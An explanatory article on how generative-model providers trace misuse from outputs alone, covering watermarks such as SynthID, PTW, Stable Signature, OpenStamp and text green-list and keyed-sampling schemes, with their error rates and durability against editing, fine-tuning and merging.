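# Controlling misuse of generative models when the provider sees only their outputs

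## What a provider can learn from outputs alone

Generative models produce text, images, audio or video on request. The organisation that trains such a model and makes it available, its provider, usually sets rules for its use, but some users break them, for example by faking a photograph of a politician or cloning a voice for a fraud. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can watch requests as they arrive. Often, though, the first sign of misuse is a finished picture or recording that somebody else has found, with nothing to show who asked for it or what they typed. The provider then has to start from the content, which researchers call the no-box setting. Providers in this setting put hidden marks in their models' outputs, use detectors for the traits of machine-made content, search stored outputs and attach signed records to files. Some governments now require marks by law.

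On 7 July 2026 an account on X posted what looked like a photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support. The picture was easy to believe because McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after going into hospital. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories uploaded the file to a public page where OpenAI lets anyone test an image for signs of its tools. The test found SynthID, an invisible signal that Google DeepMind developed and that OpenAI began putting into its images in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the signal survived even though people had been sharing the picture as screenshots on Reddit and X.

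The test showed that OpenAI's tools had made the picture, but nobody outside the company learned who had asked for it, what prompt they had used, or whether the person who posted it had also made it. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers who use the same test, tells them not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result.

Five days later, McConnell's office released a photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation facility, and social media users said that this one was AI-generated too, or that it dated from 2023. In *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, McCullough (2026) reports that several forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation. A search for marks could not have settled the matter, because a real photograph has no mark and neither does a fake from a model whose provider doesn't add one.

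### Three kinds of access

The standard terms classify these situations by what the verifier, the person testing for a mark, can access. Lukas (2024) distinguishes three cases in *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis.

- With white-box access the verifier holds the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it up. The verifier can run the model on any input and inspect every intermediate step.
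- With black-box access the verifier can send inputs of their own choice to the model, usually through a paid interface, and read the final outputs. The steps in between stay hidden.
- With no-box access the verifier has only content that the model produced, from inputs that someone else chose. Lukas assumes the worst about that someone and calls them the attacker.

A mark that can be read from a single image can also be read by a verifier who has the model, but a mark that requires access to the model can't be read from an image alone. For example, a company can plant a secret trigger in its model and, if it later suspects a rival of stealing the model, send the trigger to the rival's service and check for the expected answer. This doesn't work on a picture found on social media, because the verifier has no service to query. A no-box mark must be readable from outputs alone. *PTW* (Lukas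 and Kerschbaum, 2023), which introduced a mark trained into an image generator, assumes that the verifier gets only one image and had no control over the query that produced it. The mark therefore has to be present in every image the generator makes.

The term "no box" means that the provider receives only the suspect content, without the prompt or the random numbers the generator started from. It applies even when the provider owns the model, and Lukas and Kerschbaum give the defender the generator's parameters and the secret key. Without the prompt and the random numbers, the provider still cannot simply rerun the model and compare the results.

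Papers use "no-box" in different senses. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (2023) uses it in Lukas's sense, for a verifier who cannot even query the suspect model. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) calls much the same thing "box-free". But in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024), Hu, Jiang and colleagues use "no-box" for an attacker who tries to remove a watermark without access to the watermarking model or the detector. A claim that a watermark is weak "in the no-box setting" may therefore refer to the attacker's limited access rather than the provider's.

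Some providers cannot avoid no-box access. If a company publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, users run it on their own machines and the company sees none of that use. Other providers choose this setting, at least in part, by running a service that keeps no logs. A provider that hosts its model and keeps logs can do much more. It sees the prompt, the account and the time, it can refuse a request before generating anything, and it can match a deepfake found online against its own database. Lukas and Kerschbaum name OpenAI as a company that worked this way. They object that the provider collects, and may store, sensitive information about what every user asked, and that the restricted access hinders researchers. They wanted a way to deter misuse without such monitoring. But even a provider with full logs starts from the content alone when a journalist sends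 in a picture, because it first has to find out whether its model generated the picture.

### Four questions about a piece of content

People who ask a provider about a suspicious image tend to ask whether a generative model made it, which model it was, whose account was used, and whether the image is harmful. Each question needs different evidence, and a watermark can help answer at most the first three.

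What a provider can learn from a watermark depends on what the mark carries. A zero-bit mark carries no message, so detection reveals only whether it is present. A multi-bit mark carries a message, such as a number for the model version or the user. Companies share watermarking systems, so a zero-bit mark may not identify the provider, as it would if only that provider's key could detect it. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google's public checking site recognises content from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. OpenAI's checking service has fields for the model and the time of generation in a SynthID result, but OpenAI warns developers that either may be empty.

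A provider can rarely rule out that its own model produced a piece of content. OpenAI's help page for its checking tool lists several reasons the tool may miss the company's own content. The content may have been made before the signals existed, or with a product that does not add them. Compression, cropping or added noise may have degraded the watermark, and an audio clip may be too short. When the tool finds nothing, OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion about where the content came from.

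A mark does not help answer the fourth question. The McConnell picture is harmless in a labelled article about AI fakes and a hoax when presented as news, but the pixels, including the mark, are the same in both cases. According to the same help page, a positive result does not show that content is accurate, unedited, legally owned or in its proper context. Some content, such as a threat or working malicious code, is plainly harmful on its own, but a moderator can see that without knowing where it came from.

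A provider can ask these four questions only about outputs it can find, and much misuse leaves nothing in public. A person who gets a chatbot's advice on running a scam can act on it without publishing the text. Generated scam messages reach their victims one at a time, and a provider learns of them only if a victim passes one on. Lukas mentions a voice-deepfake fraud, reported in 2021, that cost US$35 million; a cloned voice on the telephone leaves nothing to examine unless somebody records the call. For misuse of this kind, the provider needs to see the use itself. If it cannot, or has decided not to, better marks or detectors will not help.

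### Four sources of evidence

A watermark is a hidden signal that the provider adds to content as the model generates it, and that a detector with the right secret key can find later. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) stress that the signal is deliberate. Because it doesn't rely on the model making mistakes, it need not fade as models improve. But it requires entropy, the amount of real choice the model has as it generates. If a user asks for a fixed sentence, only one output is right, so there is nowhere to put a signal. Images, audio and video leave a great deal of room for one, but text leaves little, and Zhao and colleagues found that practical text watermarks typically carry no more than a few bits of message.

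Passive detection looks for traits that generated content happens to have, so it doesn't need a mark. Payne did this by eye when he noticed waxy skin, warped machines behind the bed, and tubes that blended together and connected to nothing. Software looks for statistical signatures or uses a classifier trained on human and generated examples. Because passive detection doesn't need the provider's cooperation, it can in principle be used on any model's output. But developers don't intend these traits and keep removing them. Lukas and Kerschbaum expected that generators would eventually make images that passive methods could not tell from real ones. Zhao and colleagues add that reported error rates typically do not fall below one in a thousand, and that these rates come from limited test sets and are not guaranteed to hold for other material. They also say that most passive detectors cannot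 identify a model version, let alone a user.

In stored-output matching, the provider keeps a record of everything its model produced and compares the suspect content with it. Platforms have long done something similar with known harmful pictures. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how Meta used copy detection during the COVID-19 pandemic to flag near-duplicates of misinformation that fact-checkers had already seen. The comparison must tolerate small changes, because people crop and re-save what they share. A match can also lead the provider to the prompt and the account, which the record may hold. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method requires heavy storage and coordination between organisations, creates a store of private interactions that could leak, and does not work for models that people run themselves.

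Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to a file that record where it came from. The standard was developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of two projects whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and the New York Times. The provider records details such as the tool, the time and the kind of edit, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and tampering with the record makes it invalid. OpenAI's service classifies credentials as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. It credits an image to OpenAI's tools only if the record is trusted or valid, lists OpenAI as the issuer and includes an act of AI generation. A good record can include the model's name and the time to the second, which is more information than most marks can carry. Camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard,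 so a credential can also support the claim that a photograph is real. Such a credential could have helped McConnell's office on 12 July.

Content Credentials are easily lost because the record is attached to the picture rather than part of it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots as things that destroy the record, and all of these can happen without bad intent. The company therefore gives its images both a credential, which carries more detail, and a watermark, which is more likely to survive. In the McConnell case, the finding that Payne reports came from the watermark.

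### Making, embedding and verifying a mark

Lukas describes any marking method as three functions. KeyGen produces a secret key, partly at random so that outsiders cannot guess it. In some methods it also uses the model or its training data. Embed takes the key, a message and a model, and returns a marked model. In other methods, especially for text, the provider leaves the model unchanged and changes how it picks each output. Verify takes the suspect content, the key and the message. It extracts the message the content seems to hold, compares it with the real one and returns a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a match at least that good. If the p-value falls below a threshold set in advance, the provider treats the content as its own.

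Lukas lists six requirements for an ideal mark. He wrote them to cover stolen models as well as generated content; for content they come to this:

- Fidelity: the mark costs the model little or nothing in quality.
- Robustness: the mark survives any alteration that leaves the content in good condition.
- Integrity: the provider does not find its mark in content that its model never made.
- Capacity: the mark has room for a long message.
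- Efficiency: making keys, embedding and verifying are cheap.
- Undetectability: nobody without the key can efficiently tell that a mark is there.

Lukas defines the second and third properties, robustness and integrity, in terms of probabilities. A method is robust if, for every removal attack, there is only a small chance that Verify misses the mark and the content is still of high quality. This chance is the false negative rate. The quality condition is necessary because anyone can remove a mark by ruining the picture. A method has integrity if it has a low false positive rate, meaning that Verify rarely gives a positive result for an independent model.

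These requirements conflict. A longer message requires hiding more signal, which reduces quality somewhat. The provider also controls both error rates with the same threshold, so lowering one raises the other.

### The binomial test and false alarms at scale

How much the threshold matters is easiest to see in numbers. Say the provider's message is 40 bits long, a string of 40 zeros and ones. Verify extracts 40 bits from any image it receives, marked or not. From an unmarked image these are in effect coin flips, and about 20 will agree with the message by luck. What the provider needs to know is how often luck will produce *k* agreements or more. For a message of *n* bits Lukas gives

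p = 1 − CDF(k − 1; n, 0.5),

where CDF is the cumulative distribution function of the binomial distribution, the probability of at most *k* − 1 heads in *n* fair tosses. By hand, one counts the 40-bit strings that agree with the message in at least *k* places and divides by 2⁴⁰, the number of all such strings, which is about 1.1 trillion.

Lukas uses a threshold of 0.05 throughout the thesis. An image therefore needs at least 26 matching bits to count as a detection, since the p-value is 0.040 with 26 matches and 0.077 with 25. This might do as a first indication in a dispute over one picture, but it produces far too many false alarms for scanning. A million unmarked images would yield about 40,000 of them. If the scan also included a thousand images that came from the model, and the detector caught every one, only about one alarm in 41 would be correct.

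Requiring 35 matches lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 7 in 10 million per image. Whether that is strict enough depends on how many images are checked. Fernandez cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images online every day in 2020, and at that volume a threshold of 35 would still produce about 2,200 false alarms a day. The table shows results for several thresholds. The last column is for a marked image that someone has edited so that each bit has a one-in-five chance of coming out wrong.

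| Matches required, of 40 | Chance for one unmarked image | False alarms per million images | False alarms per 3.2 billion images | Edited marked images still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.040 | about 40,000 | about 129 million | 99% |
| 30 | 0.0011 | about 1,100 | about 3.6 million | 84% |
| 35 | 0.0000007 | about 0.7 | about 2,200 | 16% |
| 39 | 0.00000000004 | about 0.00004 | about 0.1 | 0.1% |

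The last column shows how a stricter threshold affects detection. To scan everything with less than one false alarm a day, a provider would have to require 39 of the 40 bits to match, and would then miss nearly every moderately edited image. A longer message helps a good deal. With 100 bits, requiring 81 matches keeps false alarms below one a day at the same volume, and the detector would still recognise nearly half of the edited images. This is a reason to want a longer message even if the provider has little to write in it.

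The formula assumes that the coin flips are fair and independent. If the extraction step tends to read the same bits from every dark photograph, the formula understates the risk for dark photographs. Zhao and colleagues address this by defining the false positive rate so that the bound must hold for any fixed piece of content, with only the key chosen at random. Otherwise, a detector with a low average rate could still repeatedly flag one kind of picture or the work of one kind of writer by mistake. They also point out that the rate covers only accidental matches, not forgery, in which someone deliberately places the mark on content the provider's model did not produce.

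A false positive rate for the statistical test also doesn't cover the product built around it. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini's first answer was that the picture carried signs of Google's AI tools, and its third was that Google's AI had not made it. Chance agreement between bits probably doesn't explain the change, since a fixed test should give the same result every time on the same file. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. A provider that quotes a false positive rate should be able to say whether it measured the statistical test or the answers the public receives.

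### Why a mark deters but does not prevent

Lukas states that marking can monitor and deter unintended use but cannot prevent it. This is because the model generates the image and the user publishes it before anyone runs Verify, and the mark does not stop people from opening, sharing or believing the image. The McConnell fake, for example, had already gone viral when fact-checkers tested it.

A mark deters someone only if they expect that somebody will check for it, that it will still be readable, and that they will face consequences if it is found. The public tools are weak on the last point because they identify a company but never a person, so the likely consequence for a hoaxer is that the hoax fails sooner. Users would have more to lose if they expected the provider to trace the content to their account and close it. To do that, the provider needs either a message in the mark that identifies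 the user or a stored record to match against the content.

A determined user can also switch to a model that places no mark, or to an open-weight model with the marking step removed. Zhao and colleagues still see value in marks that are easy to remove, because most users will probably never try. This seems right for most generated content, where nobody is hiding anything, but it is less reassuring for misuse, because the people with the most reason to remove a mark are the ones the provider most wants to find.

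## A mark trained into an image generator: Pivotal Tuning Watermarking

Lukas and Kerschbaum wanted to deter misuse without logging users' requests. In their paper, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, a provider offers an image generator under a contract that forbids harmful deepfakes, and a user breaks the contract. Other researchers had already marked image generators, but Lukas and Kerschbaum treated no-box verification as a separate problem and tested how far a mark could solve it. They called their method Pivotal Tuning Watermarking (PTW).

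The three generators they marked are now outdated. All belong to the StyleGAN family of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks together. The generator turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into an image, and the second network learns to tell those images from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. The StyleGANs in the paper drew human faces or animals and took no text prompt. In 2023, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues observed in *The Stable Signature* that a newer type of generator, the latent diffusion model, was already replacing GANs for most purposes. PTW is still worth describing in detail because later methods use much the same training step and have the same problem once the model is public.

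### How the provider trains the mark

Earlier watermarking methods for GANs required the provider to retrain the generator from scratch. Pivotal Tuning Watermarking (PTW) starts from an already trained generator and needs none of the original training images.

The provider first makes the key, a neural network called a decoder that reads *n* bits from any image. Training the decoder requires images that carry known messages, but an ordinary generator has no input for a message. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore add small helper networks that translate a random message into slight changes to the latent code and to at most 1% of the generator's parameters. At each training step, the provider generates one image with these changes and one without, then adjusts the decoder and the helpers together so that the decoder recovers the message and the two images look alike. After training, the provider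 keeps only the decoder.

Training, rather than a person, determines where in the picture the bits go, by finding the places where a change is least visible for each bit it carries. For faces, these were mostly the eyes and mouth, wherever the face was in the frame, while for animals the changes were spread over the whole picture.

Next the provider chooses the message *m* that its generator will carry, copies the generator and freezes the original, which serves as a fixed reference, or pivot. The provider then feeds the same random latent code to both. The original produces an image *x*₀, the copy produces an image *x*, and the provider adjusts the copy's parameters to reduce the loss

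L = LPIPS(*x*₀, *x*) + λ · H(D(*x*), *m*).

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two images look to a person, using features that a trained vision network extracts from each. D(*x*) is the decoder's reading of the copy's image, expressed as a probability *p*ᵢ that bit *i* is a one. H is the binary cross-entropy, which measures how far this reading is from the message:

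H = −Σ [*m*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

If a bit should be one and the decoder assigns that a probability of 0.9, the bit adds about 0.11 to the loss. A guess of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a confident mistake at 0.1 adds 2.3. The weight λ balances the two loss terms, and a larger λ makes the mark easier to read but alters the picture more.

The provider repeats this with fresh latent codes until the copy's images reliably carry the message, then deploys the copy. To check a suspicious picture, the provider runs the decoder on it and applies the binomial test to the bits.

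### What the mark costs

Tuning the copy took about half an hour on one graphics processor (0.5 GPU hours), and training the decoder took about 2 more GPU hours. Training StyleGAN-XL from scratch on faces at 256 × 256 pixels takes 552 GPU hours. The tuning step alone is three orders of magnitude faster, as Lukas and Kerschbaum say, but including the decoder reduces the speed-up to about 220-fold. A provider can reuse a decoder for generators with similar architectures, though a separate decoder for each gives better pictures.

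The paper measures image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual metric for image generators. FID compares 50,000 generated images with a set of real ones, using statistics of features that a vision network extracts. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. On a standard collection of faces at 256 pixels, where the unmarked StyleGAN2 scores a little over 5, a 40-bit PTW mark raised the FID by about 0.3. Of the two rival marks adapted for comparison, the older reduced quality much more than this, and the better one reduced it about as much at 20 bits as PTW did at 100.

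Longer messages quickly reduce image quality on harder material. At 1,024 pixels, embedding 100 bits worsened StyleGAN2's image quality by almost 3 points. On animal pictures it worsened quality by more than 4 points, and the mark was just about visible. Larger pictures did not make room for more bits, because the decoder shrinks every image to 224 pixels before reading it. Lukas and Kerschbaum concluded that about 40 bits is the practical length.

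A short message is also harder to notice. A classifier trained without the key on 100 or fewer labelled images could not reliably tell marked images from unmarked ones when the mark carried at most 40 bits. With 400 or more labelled images, it was right over 90% of the time at any message length, so the mark is hidden only from people who have few labelled examples.

### The robustness game

Lukas and Kerschbaum define robustness through a game between a provider and an attacker. The provider draws a key and a random message and marks a generator. The attacker gets black-box or white-box access to the marked generator, plus *R* unmarked real images, and must produce *K* = 50,000 images. For each one, a coin toss decides whether the verifier sees the attacker's image or one from the unmarked generator. The verifier then decides whether the image should carry the mark, using a p-value threshold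 of 0.05.

The evasion rate *e* is the share of the verifier's answers that are wrong. If the mark is completely removed, the verifier still gets most of the unmarked half right, so *e* is about one half, the same as guessing.

Two cheap ways of winning have to be excluded. An attacker with 50,000 real photographs could simply hand those in, so the game requires *R* to be much smaller than *K*. An attacker could also wreck the images, so the score subtracts their FID:

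success = E[*e* − FID].

Taken literally, this formula would let quality far outweigh everything else, since *e* cannot exceed 1 while the FID values in the experiments range from under 3 to over 30. In practice, the paper reports how much of the mark is left alongside the FID, so readers can judge how much quality an attacker would lose.

The mark survived attacks by people with only black-box access. Lukas and Kerschbaum tried cropping, blurring, added noise, JPEG compression, coarser colours and an upscaling method of their own. On a StyleGAN2 generator with a measured capacity of 43 bits, compression left 42 and cropping about 40. Upscaling left 33 and raised the FID from 5.4 to 11.5. Blurring on StyleGAN-XL came closest to removing the mark, leaving 12 of 49 bits, but it raised the FID from 2.7 to 10.3. They also looked for latent codes from which the generator would make good pictures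 without the mark, and found none. This is decent evidence, but it covers six attacks by people assumed to have no comparable generator of their own.

The mark failed against a holder of the parameters with 200 unmarked images, who could remove it with almost no loss of picture quality.

### The open-weight problem

On this evidence, a provider can rely on the mark only if users never get the parameters. This weakens the original motive for the mark, because a provider that keeps the parameters could also keep logs. Lukas and Kerschbaum suggest that the provider and users agree on a third party to host the generator without tampering with the mark or monitoring queries. This would give users privacy and let the provider recognise misuse, if both sides can find a host they trust.

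Pivotal Tuning Watermarking does not help a provider that wants to publish its model. Lukas's seminar abstract *Can Watermarking Control the Misuse of Deep Image Generators?* (2023) called watermarking open-source models "likely infeasible". Even for hosted models, the scheme can control misuse only if every provider marks its generators, which Lukas and Kerschbaum think is unlikely. Anyone with enough data and computing power can also train an unmarked generator and give it to others. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect marks to deter people who lack those resources.

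Developers of open-weight models have nonetheless kept working on marks stored in the parameters, mainly because the alternative is so weak. If a separate step adds the mark after generation, a user who runs the model at home can skip that step. Fernandez and colleagues point out that in the original release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, this took a change to one line of code. To remove a mark stored in the parameters, a user has to change the model itself. Many users do that anyway, without thinking about the mark, to make a model smaller or teach it a new subject. A mark that survived these ordinary changes could therefore be useful, even if a determined user could still remove it.

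### Stable Signature and later marks for image models

In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied the idea to latent diffusion models with Stable Signature. A latent diffusion model generates a compressed representation of the picture, which a final network turns into pixels. Stable Signature tunes only that final network. Tuning takes 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and one minute on one GPU. As in PTW, the loss penalizes misread bits and images that look different from the original's output.

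The network that reads the message is trained beforehand on cropped and compressed images, which makes it robust to edits. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits it reads from unmarked images are biased and correlated, but the binomial test assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. They corrected for this before setting thresholds.

With a 48-bit message and a threshold that should flag one unmarked image in a billion, Stable Signature detected 99% of unedited marked images. It detected 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. The false-positive rate is calculated from the binomial formula, since no test set of reasonable size could measure it. Watermarking did not worsen the FID for images made from text prompts. A provider could give each customer a copy of the generator with its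 own message.

Fernandez and colleagues considered users who tamper with the model, and reported that the pictures deteriorated before the mark was gone. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that the mark can be removed from the model while the pictures keep their quality. Lukas and Kerschbaum's result for GANs therefore also held for the models that replaced GANs.

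Stable Signature is still the usual reference point. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, treats it as the most representative method of its kind. Newer methods mostly move the mark deeper into the model or make it harder to leave out:

- DistriMark, from *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025), places the mark in the compressed representation and ties the last network to it. If a user bypasses the mark, picture quality drops sharply. This deals with somebody who switches the mark off, which is an easier problem than somebody who retrains the model.
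- *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trains the main part of the generator on representations that already carry a mark. For a diffusion model, the share of bits read correctly was 94.8%, against 95.2% for the separate marking tool it learned from, and the FID was slightly better (10.9 against 11.4). These figures concern edited pictures, so they are no evidence about edited models.
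- *LoRA-Key* (2026) puts an ownership mark in a LoRA, a small set of extra parameters that people attach to an image model. The mark remained detectable with three popular models that others had made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4. This helps the maker of an add-on more than the provider of the model, since a user who wants unmarked pictures can do without the add-on.

### How long marks last in language models

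The most systematic durability tests are on text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability. One common type of mark raises the probabilities of tokens on a secret list. For a published model, the developer has to train this change into the parameters, usually by distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a version of itself with the change applied from outside.

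Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, asked whether such marks survive what people ordinarily do to a model they have downloaded. They picked four kinds of change:

- Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- Pruning sets some of the parameters to zero.
- Merging blends the parameters of two related models.
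- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested marks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Nearly all of them survived quantization and pruning, which makes sense because both procedures are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging the marked model with the unmarked original greatly weakened most marks, and full fine-tuning weakened them further. Fine-tuning on general web text reduced the detection rate for a distilled mark from 99% to 35% after 500 steps and to 22% after 2,500, with a detector that also flags 5% of unmarked text. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage when the mark was tested on news text, but the mark faded faster on mathematical text. They concluded that no existing method was durable.

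More marked training text also helped. A mark was distilled into GPT-2, a small, old model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the mark was still recognisable in 91% of texts, compared with 66% for the usual amount. Doing the same for a large model would be expensive, and it is unclear whether the gain would carry over.

Two later methods allow a rough comparison. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *OpenMarkX* that a model often learns only part of a fixed marking rule, while the detector still tests for the whole rule. Their method, OpenMark, trains the rule and the model together, so the detector looks for the pattern the model has actually learned. It also trains the model to resist the parameter changes most likely to erase that pattern. *MarkTune* (2025) reports on another mark stored in the parameters.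 The table shows the share of marked texts that the detector still recognised. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the Llama 2 figures, and Xue and colleagues measured the Llama 3 figures. Only the two Llama 3 rows are directly comparable.

| Mark | False positive rate | Unaltered | Quantized to 8 bits | Merged half and half | Fine-tuned on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled mark, Llama 2 | 5% | 99% | 99% | 50% | 55% |
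| Distilled mark, Llama 3 | 5% | 96% | 91% | 30% | 23% |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 | 5% | 99% | 93% | 57% | 37% |
| MarkTune | 1% | 96% | 75% | 58% | no full fine-tuning test |

OpenMark lasts longer than the distilled mark and reduces text quality less. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a reference model, rose from 3.6 for unmarked Llama 3 to 4.2 with OpenMark and 4.9 with the distilled mark. OpenMark lowered accuracy on four reasoning tests by at most 0.43 percentage points. However, its detection rate after modest fine-tuning is still only 37%, and it falls to 17% if the detector may flag only 1% of unmarked text. Xue and colleagues also ran an image generator through their platform with a compatible mark. They detected 90% of its pictures at a 1% false positive rate, and FID was 4.6% worse.

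Merging may be the easier problem to solve. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a training method designed to help a watermark survive merging, and tests it by merging the marked model with several fine-tuned models, over several rounds and with three merging algorithms. The mark lasted significantly longer than a standard distilled mark, and the model performed equally well with either.

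Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, avoid retraining the language model altogether. A model's last layer multiplies its internal state *h* by a matrix *U* to give every possible next token a score. OpenStamp replaces *U* with *U* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* raises the scores of tokens on one of several secret lists, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which list. To test a text of *T* tokens, the developer computes

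score = (1/*T*) Σ log [*p*_marked(*x*ₜ) / *p*_original(*x*ₜ)],

the average over all tokens of how much more probable each one is under the marked model than under the original, given the text before it. The test does not need the user's prompt, but it does need the parameters of both versions of the model.

On Llama 2, at a 1% false positive rate, OpenStamp recognised nearly all texts from the published model and from quantized copies, and 91% after another model had paraphrased them. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions left detection intact on news text but cut it to 70% on assistant-style answers, the outputs a provider would care about most. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened the mark further, but less than it weakened rival marks. The marked model's accuracy on three standard tests was indistinguishable from the unmarked model's.

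The main drawback is verification. The developer has to run each suspicious text through both versions of the model, and the score has no p-value because its typical value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A threshold that gives 1% false positives on news articles may give a different rate on student essays. OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original last layer private. Developers therefore cannot use it on a model whose original weights are already public, and copies people have already downloaded remain unmarked.

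## A mark in word choice: SynthID-Text

A provider that runs its language model on its own servers can mark text without training the mark into the parameters. The model only computes how likely each possible next token is. Separate software then draws a token at random, and SynthID-Text puts the mark into that draw. It shares a name with Google DeepMind's image mark but is a different method. Google uses it in its chatbot Gemini, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark in new Claude models as a version of it. The detector needs the text and the key but not the prompt or the model, so SynthID-Text suits the no-box setting better than OpenStamp, whose detector has to run two versions of the model on every suspicious text.

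### How a language model picks a word

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step it gives every token a score, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ) / Σ exp(*l*ᵢ),

where *l*ₖ is the logit of token *k*. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

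Entropy is high after "The soup was", where a model might give "hot" and "thin" about the same probability. It is close to zero after "Barack", because nearly all the probability goes to "Obama".

### The green-list scheme

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) marked text by favouring part of the vocabulary. Before each token is chosen, the software hashes the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which is favoured, and a red list. Anyone with the key needs only the text to rebuild every list and count the green tokens.

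In the simplest version, the software never picks a red token. Writers who don't know the lists pick red ones about half the time, so the chance that they write *T* tokens without a red one is 1/2ᵀ, or about 1 in 65,000 for 16 tokens. But "Obama" will be on the red list half the time, and the model then cannot write the name.

The version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens before the softmax. With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red word "Obama" has a probability of 99% and a green alternative has 1%, the alternative rises only to about 7%, and the model still writes "Obama" about 93% of the time.

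To test a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the detector computes

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. Unmarked text scores above 4 about 3 times in 100,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The marked texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were mostly low-entropy, typically ones in which the model was repeating memorised text. It caught every text in the three quarters with the most entropy.

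Repetition can mislead this detector. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human author who writes the full name thirty times produces thirty green tokens. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

The scheme also changes what the model writes. In the 99-to-1 example, the unlikely word can be green and the likely one red, the unlikely word can be red and the likely one green, or both can be the same colour. Averaged over these cases, the unlikely word's probability rises from 1% to about 2.3%. The distortion is small, but it happens at every step, and a company selling a chatbot has reason to avoid it.

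### Aaronson's keyed random numbers

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, had already found a way to watermark text without changing the probability of each token. He described it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Ordinary software uses random numbers to draw each token. Aaronson proposed replacing them with pseudorandom numbers computed with a secret key. These look random to anyone without the key, but the provider can compute them again later.

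He gave the details in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token *i*, the function takes the candidate together with the four tokens before it and returns a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that candidate a probability *p*ᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the function gives them the numbers 0.6 and 0.9. The first word scores 0.6^1.25 = 0.53 and the second scores 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the software writes the second, less likely word. If that word's number had been 0.85, it would have scored 0.44 and the software would have written the first word instead. An unlikely word needs a number close to 1 to be chosen.

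The rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the token with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) also has the smallest −ln(*r*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ. When *r*ᵢ is uniformly random, this second quantity has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*ᵢ. When the rates of several such events add up to one, event *i* comes first with probability *p*ᵢ.

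The detector doesn't know the probabilities, because it has no prompt to give the model. But it can recompute the *r* of every token in the text, and it adds up

score = Σ ln(1/(1 − *r*)).

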